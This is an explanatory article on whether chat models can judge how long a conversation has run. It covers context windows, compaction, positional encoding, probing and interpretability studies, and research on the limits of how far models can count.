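# Whether language models can tell how long a conversation has run

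## What a model sees of a conversation

A chat model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a language model trained to answer messages. A person who has been chatting all afternoon usually knows it, because they remember starting after lunch or notice how small the scroll bar has become. The model has no such memory or scroll bar. It receives text and produces more text, so it can only estimate the conversation's length from the text it receives. How well it can do this matters to anyone who hopes a model will detect, without being told, that a session has gone on too long.

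### From messages to one text

Text reaches the model as tokens, the units it reads and writes. A token can be a single character, a piece of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The ratio varies between languages, and between models because they split text differently. A capital letter or a leading space can also change how a word is split.

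A turn is one message from the user or the model, and an exchange is a user's message and its reply. Software joins the turns into one sequence before the model receives them. This process is easiest to follow in open models, whose formats anyone can inspect. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used code library for such models, starts with a list of messages, each labelled with a role: "user", "assistant" for the model, or "system" for standing instructions. The software turns this list into a single string of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking. For many models it also adds a marker at the end that opens the assistant's next message. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because all it does is continue a sequence. The formatted chats in the guide contain no message numbers or times.

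The markers also use tokens. In Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers connecting their software to Claude, a request containing only the words "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 tokens. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, two words should need about three. Markers and other structure presumably account for much of the difference.

Ahead of the user's first message there is usually a system prompt, a block of instructions from whoever built the product. Programs called agents, which call a model again and again to get a task done, put this block at the head of every call, as Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, explain in a mathematical study of how software shortens long conversations. The system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs to several hundred lines. Everything the model gets for one reply, including instructions, earlier messages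 and the results of any tools, is its context. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI both count the reply itself against it. In paid Claude chats the window ranges from 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, to a million, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

The model keeps nothing of a conversation after it replies. *Multi-round Conversation*, a programmers' guide from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, gives an example. A program sends a list containing one message, which asks for the highest mountain in the world, and the model answers Mount Everest. The user then asks, "What is the second?" The program now has to send three messages: the original question, the model's answer and the new question. Without the first two, "the second" would refer to nothing. By the fourth question the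 list has seven messages, and the model processes all of them from the beginning.

By default, Anthropic's interface requires the programmer to resend the whole conversation with each new message, and OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message. The company then does the resending, but little else changes. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input on each request.

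Each response from Anthropic's interface comes with a record of how many tokens went in and how many came out. This record goes to the program, which adds only the content of the reply to the history. The model sees a token count only if software writes one into the context. A developer can arrange this, and Anthropic's system does it automatically for some Claude models. The model also has no internal clock that runs between replies.

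### Tokens, turns and hours

"How long have we been talking?" can refer to the amount of text, the number of messages or the time elapsed, and none of these determines the others. The greeting in Anthropic's guide, "Hello, Claude" with the reply "Hello!", uses 18 tokens. A request to summarize a pasted 500-page book uses around 200,000. Both are single exchanges, but the same 200,000 tokens could also hold 400 exchanges of 500 tokens each.

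The text of a conversation is an even weaker guide to how much time has passed. Tirmazi and colleagues give the output speed of Claude Fable 5 as about 65 tokens a second, so a 650-token answer takes about ten seconds to write. The user may then reply within a minute or several days later, and the model receives the same text in both cases unless software adds a date.

### Visible length and session length

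Visible length is the number of tokens or turns in the context when the model replies. Session length is how long the user's conversation has run, in turns, tokens or hours, including any parts that have dropped out of the context. In a short chat without tools, the two are nearly the same. Routine context management makes them diverge, and most of it is invisible to the user.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users see little or none of it. The software may also drop this reasoning before the next turn, so the model can't see it either. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, 128 of a reply's 148 tokens are reasoning. Dropping them would remove more than four fifths of what the model wrote.

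Whether a model sees its reasoning from earlier turns depends on the product. Under the rules in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, that reasoning stays out of the context unless the model used a tool, in which case the program must send it back every time. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers using the company's downloadable models to drop old reasoning after a final answer. Anthropic began keeping all earlier reasoning with Claude Opus 4.5. Its newer models also do this by default, while older ones keep only the reasoning from the last turn.

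When a user switches models mid-conversation, the length visible to the model can fall and later rise again, even though the session only gets longer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the interface leaves it out while Opus is answering and restores it when the user goes back to Fable.

Compaction removes far more. When a conversation nears some limit, the software has a model summarize it and replaces the original messages with the summary. It may summarize everything or, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains, leave the last few turns word for word. The full transcript usually stays in storage, but Tirmazi and colleagues explain that agents don't go back to it because doing so would be too slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, making a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost about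 $13 and take about 26 minutes for every message the user sends. So the agent keeps using the existing summary, and the next compaction summarizes that summary.

Ordinary chat products do this too. On paid Claude plans with code execution switched on, Claude summarizes earlier messages as the chat approaches the limit. The user can still scroll up through the full history, but the model may be working from a few paragraphs of summary.

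The default summary prompt in Anthropic's *Context editing* calls for the task, the current state of the work, discoveries, next steps and things worth preserving, such as the user's preferences. A summary could also include the number of messages it replaces or the conversation's starting time, but the prompt doesn't call for either. In the paper's example, a history of more than 50 exchanges and nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. According to the summary, Claude has analyzed 52 files, which suggests a long job but doesn't give its length. Developers can't check whether OpenAI's compacted history includes such details, because OpenAI returns it in an encrypted form that people are not meant to read.

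Trimming leaves less behind than compaction does. Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions in a footnote that chat products can manage the context window "first in, first out", dropping the oldest messages as new ones arrive. Tirmazi and colleagues describe developer tools that keep only a set number of recent messages, and others that cut from the middle. If a tool keeps the last 20 messages, the model sees the same number at message 20 as at message 2,000, and unless the software marks the gap, the model has no direct sign that anything is missing. Anthropic's method for clearing old tool results is more informative because it replaces each result with a placeholder.

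Opening a new chat takes the visible length back to almost nothing. If someone spends a long evening starting six chats about the same quarrel with a landlord, each context holds only a short conversation. Memory features carry some of the content across. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can bring preferences and details from past chats into a new one, although it does not retain everything. The new chat may well begin with the fact that there is a quarrel, but the model can't tell from that fact how many hours the user has already spent on it.

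The context is longer than the conversation the user sees because it also includes the system prompt, remembered details, and descriptions of the tools the model can use. In a product with many connected tools, the context may already contain thousands of tokens when the user has typed only "hi".

Tool results add more text to the context as the work goes on. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a request to Codex to fix an error in a file. The model calls a tool to read the file, and the software adds the contents to the context. The model then proposes a patch, and the software adds a confirmation. Next, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and the software adds a large block of output. The user has sent only one message by this point. A single message can set off dozens of these steps, and the labels don't always clearly distinguish them from real turns. In Anthropic's format, tool results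 arrive in messages with the role "user", so a model that counted the "user" labels would include messages no user wrote.

### A 60-exchange chat

Suppose a user has had 60 exchanges with a model over four hours, each with a 200-token question and an 1,800-token answer, and no hidden reasoning or tools. The product adds 1,000 tokens of instructions and compacts the history when the context passes 100,000 tokens, the default threshold in Anthropic's developer kit. This happens after exchange 50, when the context reaches 1,000 + 50 × 2,000 = 101,000 tokens. A 2,500-token summary replaces all 50 exchanges, and the last ten exchanges follow it.

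The user now asks how long the chat has been going. Not counting this question, the context holds 1,000 + 2,500 + 10 × 2,000 = 23,500 tokens.

| | The session so far | In the context |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 60 | 10 |
| Turns | 120 | 20, plus a summary |
| Tokens | 120,000 | 23,500, including 1,000 of hidden instructions |
| Time | 4 hours | no record |

A model that counted perfectly would report ten exchanges, a sixth of the true number, and about a fifth of the session's tokens. Better counting can't fix this, because the 50 missing exchanges aren't in the text the model sees. A careful model might notice the summary and reply that the chat must have run for more than ten exchanges. But unless the summary included a figure, the model would have little basis for choosing between 15 and 150.

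### Counting, estimating and being told

The model in this example could get a figure for the conversation's length by counting, by estimating, or by being told. Counting the items one by one gives an exact number but covers only what is in the context. An estimate based on the amount of text, or on clues in it, is rough but can account for text that is no longer visible. For instance, a summary that mentions 52 analyzed files suggests that a long job came before it. Software can also write a figure into the context, and some Claude models receive a running statement of the tokens used and left. If the software has kept its tally since the first message, its figure can give the true session length, which the model couldn't recover by counting in this example.

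If a model has a token counter in its context, a correct report of 35,000 tokens shows only that it can read a number, so an experiment on counting has to keep such figures out of the context. Figures supplied by software can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that after a web search, its developer kit can count the same tokens several times because the search tool read them repeatedly. In its example, the kit calculates 334,400 tokens for a conversation that may hold only 63,000, and compacts the conversation too early.

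## How a transformer represents its position in the text

If no software writes a token count into the context, any figure for the conversation's length has to come from the network's own processing of the text. Some older models gave each position its own label, so the network had a direct signal of how many tokens had come before. Most open models today have no such label. A rough signal of position can still arise because these models read in one direction only, but exact position is much harder to preserve over a length such as 40,000 tokens.

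Position here means position in the context, so even a perfect signal would leave out anything that compaction had removed.

### Why attention scores depend only on distance

Chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. Information passes from one token to another only through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token, plus a key vector and a value vector for every token it can attend to. It scores how well the query matches each key by taking their dot product. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values.

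On their own, attention scores ignore word order, so designers add information about position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) explains that GPT-3 has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's own vector at the start. Token 1,500, for example, gets the vector for position 1,500. The drawback is that the model has no vectors for positions beyond a fixed maximum.

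Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, works differently. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, call it the dominant choice in open models. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take a query q at position m and a key k at position n, and write R(m) for a rotation by m times some fixed angle. The score is then

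(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

On the right-hand side, m and n appear only as the difference n − m. If the fixed angle is one degree, tokens 40 and 50 rotate by 40 and 50 degrees, which adds 10 degrees to the angle between their arrows. Rotating tokens 40,040 and 40,050 also adds 10 degrees. A dot product depends only on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them, so the score is the same in both places. A real head has many pairs, each with its own fixed angle, and the absolute positions cancel in all of them.

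The rotated query R(m)q, taken alone, depends on the absolute position m. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists the belief that RoPE contains no absolute position among common misunderstandings, because absolute position cancels only in the dot product. But the head uses the rotated vectors only to compute attention scores, and RoPE leaves the values the head passes on unrotated, so RoPE itself does not pass a token's absolute position, such as 40,000, to later layers.

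### How position can arise anyway

A chat model writes from left to right, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a rule called the causal mask. The number of tokens that attention averages over therefore grows through the text, from five at token 5 to 40,000 at token 40,000, and the network can use this difference to estimate a token's position.

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a transformer with no position encoding at all could recover every token's position in its first layer. Their proof constructs a single head. Suppose the context opens with a special start marker, and the head gives every token the same score s. At position n the head can see n tokens, so each gets the weight

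eˢ / (n × eˢ) = 1/n

Now let the value be 1 for the start marker and 0 for every other token. The head's output is

(1/n × 1) + (1/n × 0) + … + (1/n × 0) = 1/n

An attention head whose queries are all zeros gives every token a score of zero, so each of the n tokens it attends to gets a weight of 1/n. This also holds with RoPE, because rotating the keys doesn't change a score of zero. In the proof, the next part of the layer then converts 1/n into n.

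The proof assumes exact arithmetic, while models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers lie roughly 0.4 to 0.8% apart. Two outputs that differ by much less than this will usually round to the same number.

| Position n | 1/n | 1/(n + 1) | Difference | Positions that round to the same value as n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00990 | 1% | only 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00009999 | 0.01% | about 9,963 to 10,010 |
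| 40,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0000249994 | 0.0025% | about 39,850 to 40,040 |

At token 40,000, this head could distinguish its position from 20,000 or 41,000, but not from 39,900. Higher precision would only move the problem to later positions. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), a network needs rapidly growing weights to separate neighbouring positions this way, because the values get closer together as they approach zero.

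The single head is only an illustration. Real models combine hundreds of heads over many layers and often do parts of the calculation at higher precision, and several coarse signals together can indicate position more precisely than any one alone. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models without position encoding, the models' attention patterns were closer to those of models that encode the distance between tokens than to those of models that encode absolute position.

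Attention heads that favour nearby tokens also give a weaker signal of position. If a head puts nearly all its weight on the last 50 tokens, its output hardly depends on whether 1,000 or 40,000 tokens came before. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position helps to predict attention, beyond what the distance between tokens predicts, in small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, all of which use RoPE. In 256-token Wikipedia texts, absolute position explained an additional 30% of the variation for the first five tokens in a Llama model, but only 0.3% after token 200.

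The study traced the effect to two sources. One is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens divide their attention among more tokens. The other is the first token, which can attend only to itself. If every context opens with the same start marker, the vector at that position is always the same, and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point. However, the study measures how strongly position shapes attention, so a faint effect late in the text doesn't rule out position information elsewhere in the vectors.

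### Reading position out of trained models

Researchers look for information about position with probes. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some property, here a token's position, from the vectors inside a larger network. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, although the larger network may not use it.

Early evidence came from Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), who trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and no position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, they reported that these models predicted text almost as well as ordinary ones. A probe found no position information at the bottom of the network, but plenty within four layers. By the middle layers, the probe could place a token about as accurately as in a model with learned position labels, though it became less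 accurate further into the text. The models also relied on word order, since shuffling the preceding tokens raised the average prediction error (measured as loss) from about 4 to about 11.

A position signal can appear even without training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors into a network with random weights, and a probe could still estimate position. In an untrained network, each head averages almost evenly over the preceding text, so its output varies less as the text goes on, with a variance proportional to one over the position. Similarly, the average of 1,000 dice rolls is usually much closer to 3.5 than the average of ten. Late positions are hard to tell apart because the variance barely changes between them, just as the average of 1,001 rolls behaves almost exactly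 like the average of 1,000. After full training, the lowest layer still showed this pattern, but higher layers departed from it.

Models with RoPE contain similar information. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged a network's internal vectors at each position over 32,000 texts. Averaging removes most of the effect of the texts' content and leaves a "positional vector" for each position. They studied variants of a 1.1-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token window. After one layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive positional vectors, but by the seventh layer the vectors differed across the whole window.

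The positional vectors of later tokens depend heavily on those of the first few. In the RoPE variant, Dong and colleagues removed the differences between the first four tokens' positional vectors and the average. The similarity of the positional vectors beyond token 256 to their originals then fell to 0.17, where 1 means the same direction. Doing the same to tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99.

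This route is limited in models where each head sees only a window of recent tokens. With a 512-token window, position information from the start of the text travels at most 512 tokens further in each layer, and all tokens beyond its reach have the same positional vector. In a 20-layer model where every layer worked this way, the information would reach only about token 10,000.

In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained small six-layer models on texts of up to 512 tokens and probed each layer for position. The probe explained up to 99% of the variation in absolute position in the version with learned position labels, but only 6 to 32%, depending on the layer, in the RoPE version. The RoPE version represented local position much better than absolute position, and the probe explained up to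 73% of the variation in how far a token was through its sentence.

But these models are encoders, which analyze text and don't write replies. Every token in an encoder can attend to every other token, before or after it. The first and last tokens both average over all 512, so the number of tokens averaged doesn't indicate position. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders to exclude the contribution of a causal mask. Haviv and colleagues had already shown that this contribution is large. Without a causal mask or position encoding, their model failed almost completely at predicting missing words. The low RoPE scores therefore show that RoPE alone supplies little information about absolute position, but a chat model also has a causal mask and may still have that information.

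The positional vectors are better evidence about chat models, because they come from a model that combines RoPE with a causal mask. But they cover only 2,048 tokens, and the probes cover at most 1,024. A rough signal at token 40,000 is plausible, but these experiments don't demonstrate one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

The most detailed account of counting inside a chat model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), covers a much shorter stretch of text. It explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of its place in a line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. To do this it has to count characters, because tokens aren't labelled with their lengths and nothing in the text marks the margin.

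One of the test passages has a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line only to 46. The model has to combine the current character count, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't written yet. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku placed the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

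To see how the network stores the character count, the researchers averaged its internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, almost all of which fits into six dimensions. The twists keep neighbouring counts distinct in a small space, whereas a straight line would need either enormous numbers at the far end or neighbours too close together to tell apart. The researchers also found ten "features", patterns of activity that each respond to one stretch of the curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the stretches widen as the count rises. The stored count is therefore somewhat imprecise, and a probe trained on these vectors is typically off by about five characters.

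The count comes from heads that use the last line break as a reference point, much as the 1/n head uses the start marker. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens. The attention left on the line break indicates how many tokens have passed since it. In effect, the head multiplies that number by the average token length and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads shift their attention at other distances. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

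Each line break also carries the width of the line it ended, stored along a second curve. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare this width with the current line's character count. A boundary head rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count matches best with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish them. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

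A model might not use a pattern found in its vectors, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku used this one by altering it. When they erased the six dimensions of the count in an early layer, Haiku's predictions got much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminum passage, they replaced the part of the vectors that represented 42 characters with the average for other counts. This change alone altered whether Haiku predicted a line break.

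The researchers also produced what they call visual illusions. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" as well as to line breaks, probably because "@@" is a separator in listings of code changes, where a count may need to restart. Putting "@@" into the aluminum passage, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or separators, and they tended to draw the most attention from the counting heads. The illusion also worked when a prompt asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

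### From one line to a whole conversation

Haiku's count of the characters in a line shows that a commercial chat model can keep and use a running count that isn't given in its input, without being told to. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for the row and column numbers of tables. Counting rows is closer to counting turns than counting characters is, since rows and turns both have recognizable markers.

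A line of 150 characters is about 35 tokens, and the count restarts at each line break, whereas a context of 40,000 tokens is more than a thousand times as long and has no resets. The features that cover wider ranges as the count rises, like the less precise guesses of Haviv and colleagues' probe, suggest that precision falls with distance from the start of the count. Neither study measured how far it would fall over a long conversation.

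Training also rewards tracking the length of a conversation much less than tracking the position in a line of wrapped text. Wrapped text is common in training data, and a model that loses track of its position in a line soon makes a wrong prediction, but whether a chat is at 40,000 or 45,000 tokens rarely affects the next word. Networks also seem to discard position information they don't need. In Lequeu and colleagues' encoder with learned labels, the probe could read position almost perfectly in the early layers, but most of that information was gone by the last layer. A further experiment traced at least part of the loss to the demands of word prediction. Haviv and colleagues also saw position information decline in the final layers of one-way models.

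To keep count over a whole conversation, a model would need different reference points. It could count tokens from the first token, and count turns by the markers that open each message. The "@@" illusion suggests that the turn count might be wrong if a user pasted in a long chat log, which could add dozens of things that look like turns. This is a guess, since Gurnee and colleagues tested only short passages.

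A model might not be able to report its position accurately even if it has a good internal signal of it. A probe reads the vectors directly and is trained on thousands of examples labeled with the true position, while a chat model has to put its estimate into words, usually without such training. Haiku's comparisons of short pieces of text suggest that models can use length information in an explicit answer when the lengths are small. For long conversations, the only way to find out is to ask models and check their answers.

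## Exact counting and where it breaks down

A rough internal signal of position is little use to a user unless the model can turn it into a number. Dai and Fan (2026) tested the simplest version of this in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* by asking 205 models to count the letters in strings of identical letters. The median counting limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627. A chat of 40,000 tokens is more than 60 times as long as the highest limit.

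The design of transformers doesn't rule out counting further, but theoretical work explains why an exact count is hard to compute in one pass and why writing the count down step by step should help.

### Counting in a single pass

People count a pile of apples by keeping a running total and adding one for each apple. A transformer can't easily do this in one pass, because each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. A total computed at one token isn't available to the next token until the following layer. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, point out that passing the total from one token to the next therefore requires another layer each time. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so it could pass on a running total about 80 times, however long the text was.

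Attention offers a faster way to count because it combines information from the whole text in one step. However, it takes an average, which loses the total. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) show this in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* by repeating a text. Two thirds of the tokens are "a" in both "a b a" and "a b a a b a". Without information about position, an attention layer gives the same output for both, although the second has twice as many a's.

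A marker that occurs once in every text, like the start marker the 1/n head uses, restores the missing information. With the marker added, the share of "a" in the first text is 2/4 and the marker's share is 1/4, a ratio of 2. In the second text, the shares are 4/7 and 1/7, a ratio of 4.

### What transformers can count in theory

Yehudai and colleagues study a model that must count how often the last token of a text appears in that text. The difficulty depends on the vocabulary size (the number of different tokens), the embedding size (the number of values in each token's vector) and the text's length.

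If the embedding size is at least as large as the vocabulary, each token can have its own dimension. With three tokens, "a" could be (1, 0, 0), "b" (0, 1, 0) and "c" (0, 0, 1). The vectors of "a b a c" then add up to (2, 1, 1), a tally of the text's tokens. Yehudai and colleagues prove that in this case a single layer with one head can count perfectly in a text of any length. But chat models usually have many more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap and each token adds a little to the tallies of others. Once the vocabulary is at least twice the embedding size, the error of this method on some texts grows at least as fast as the square root of their length.

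Another method works with a larger vocabulary. The head attends only to copies of the token being counted, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c. The feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector after attention, then has to convert 1/c into c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this network's width must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

Adding layers doesn't remove the problem. If the embedding size and the weights stay fixed while the vocabulary grows, some pair of tokens, x and y, must have almost the same vector. Suppose one input is N copies of x followed by an x, and another is N copies of y followed by an x. The correct counts of x differ by N, but the network receives almost the same input both times, so it must be wrong by nearly N/2 on at least one of them. Larger weights can magnify the difference between x and y, but they make the calculation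 unstable and hard to learn. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small models, errors rose as the vocabulary outgrew the embedding size, and extra layers and heads only delayed the rise.

These limits apply to picking out one kind of token among many, such as the marker that opens a user's message. Counting all the tokens avoids these limits because every token adds one, but it still requires enough precision to distinguish neighbouring totals.

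Shaffy and colleagues examined that remaining difficulty in October 2026. Their model has a single attention layer with one head, and it counts the spaces in a text made up of only spaces, letters and an end marker. Suppose the marker gets γ times as much attention as one space. In a text of n spaces, the spaces together get a share of

n / (n + γ)

If γ is 1, the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4, in smaller and smaller steps. The model can recover n by scaling the share up and rounding only if the steps are nearly equal, which requires a very large γ. In Shaffy and colleagues' construction, counting reliably up to length L requires a γ of about 2L², which is 20,000 for 100 tokens and 2 million for 1,000.

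The model's trained vectors must also grow with the length of the text. If the text is ten times as long, they must be about ten times as large in a model without layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size. They must be about 32 times as large with plain normalization after attention, and about 6 times as large if that normalization is followed by a learned scaling. With plain normalization before attention, no weights work beyond a certain length.

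A model can avoid this growth by giving every possible count its own score and choosing the count with the highest score, because the shares stay in the right order however close together they get. This is closer to how a chat model chooses its next token. But in the models that Shaffy and colleagues trained, the smallest gap between the winning score and the next one fell from about a thousandth at a maximum length of 100 to about a millionth at 1,000. A large model has many layers and heads, so these small gaps are only a possible explanation for its mistakes.

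The results are more hopeful for yes-or-no questions about counts. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers can decide any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the product of the counts of "nvidia", "intel" and "deal" exceeds some value. Their proof requires an end marker but no position encoding or causal mask. For example, a network can check whether a token occurs more than 50 times by comparing the token's share of the text with 50 times the marker's share.

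This matters for monitoring, since a monitor may only need to detect whether a session has passed some limit. Training may not produce the necessary weights, though. Sälzer and colleagues cite many studies in which transformers easily learn whether a text has more a's than b's but struggle to learn whether the number of a's is even. Adding one "a" always changes whether the number is even, but rarely changes whether a's outnumber b's.

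### Counting step by step

A model can get around the limit its layers place on counting by writing out its reasoning. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) explain in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* that it can write the current total after each item and then read it back. Each token it writes gets another pass through all the layers, so the number of steps depends on how much the model writes. With unlimited space and no errors, it could count to any number.

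Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with strings of a's and b's. They also varied the formatting, because a tokenizer usually merges two to four consecutive letters into one token. Adding quotation marks and commas gave each letter its own token. The table shows how often the model counted the a's correctly.

| | Direct answer, 10–20 letters | Step by step, 10–20 letters | Direct answer, 30–40 letters | Step by step, 30–40 letters |
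|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 30% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
| One token per letter | 51% | 97% | 8% | 56% |

Step-by-step counting helped greatly when the model could process each letter separately, but when letters shared a token, it helped only with the shorter strings. The vector for a token such as "str" doesn't necessarily encode its letters, so a model can miscount at the first token of "strawberry" even if it adds correctly.

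Tokenization causes counting mistakes when the items are smaller than tokens, but it is a poor explanation for mistakes with larger items. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven models on counting the items in short lists. Items made of random characters used about four times as many tokens as common words, but every model counted them more accurately, perhaps because they were easier to tell apart.

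Even with separate tokens, GPT-4o mini got just over half of the longer strings right. Yehudai and colleagues found similar problems when they had Gemma 2, a small Google model, reason step by step. It added items that weren't in the text or wrote as if it had run code, and its errors still grew with length.

### How far models count

Dai and Fan designed their test so that only the count matters. In the basic prompt, they repeated the letter "a" with commas in between and asked for the count as a single integer. They started with one letter and added one at a time, testing each model once at every length with tools switched off. They gave no credit for close answers.

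They define counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. To find it, they try every possible cut-off k in the record of n answers. Let c₁ be the number of correct answers up to the cut-off and c₂ the number after it, so that the accuracies are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The capacity is the k that maximizes the log-likelihood

c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

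on the condition that p₁ is above one half and p₂ below it. They accept a cut-off only if two accuracies fit the record clearly better than one. A model that slips once at 23 letters, is otherwise right up to 50 and then fails has a capacity of 50. Using the first mistake instead would be misleading, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model gave a correct answer at some greater length.

There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested many models both with and without reasoning. The highest capacity was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Capacity was 317 for Claude Fable 5, 352 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count far below the test's ceiling of 3,000.

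Progress has been slow. The median was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, a 1.6-fold increase, although the 2023 group has only four models. The median context window grew about 80-fold over the same period, from 12,288 tokens to a million. Newer models don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but the next two releases, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, didn't reach 160.

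How far a model can count also depends on the symbols and separators used. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in how far a model could count (on a logarithmic scale). Differences between combinations explained 6%, and the rest came from interactions and chance. Some models therefore count further than others in general, but a limit measured on one format can be badly wrong for another. The number of tokens per letter explained only about 1% of the variation within a model.

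Repeated tests usually gave similar limits, though a single test could differ from the others by 20 to 30%. The pattern of mistakes is distinctive enough that Dai and Fan used it to expose a company reselling access to AI models. Eight products sold under different Claude names made nearly the same mistakes, and the operator confirmed that they all ran on the same model.

A chat model would normally have to keep count while doing other work. Dai and Fan imitated this by putting a second task before the letters. Following a chain of links from word to word cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third in all five repeats. The same task made no clear difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the other tasks had little effect on either model.

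### How the count goes wrong

Accuracy drops abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to about a tenth of the capacity. In repeated tests, Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 letters and at most 20% of the time by 345.

Many wrong answers past the limit are off by one to five. In longer strings, errors of exactly 50 or 100 also become common, and some models give the same few round numbers whatever the true count is. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so it might answer 197 for a string of 297. Both small and large errors come as equally precise numbers, though an estimate off by two would be good enough for most purposes and one off by a third might not be.

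Dai and Fan tested whether the missing hundred was a slip in writing out the digits by asking Gemini for the number in words. It still left out exactly 100 in half of its errors. When they asked only for the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths of up to 479. The error therefore arises before the model writes its final answer, perhaps in its reasoning.

### Why reasoning doesn't raise the median

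Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero, although the theory implies that reasoning should raise these limits considerably. Reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. Individual models varied widely, as these examples show.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 382 | 290 |
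| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

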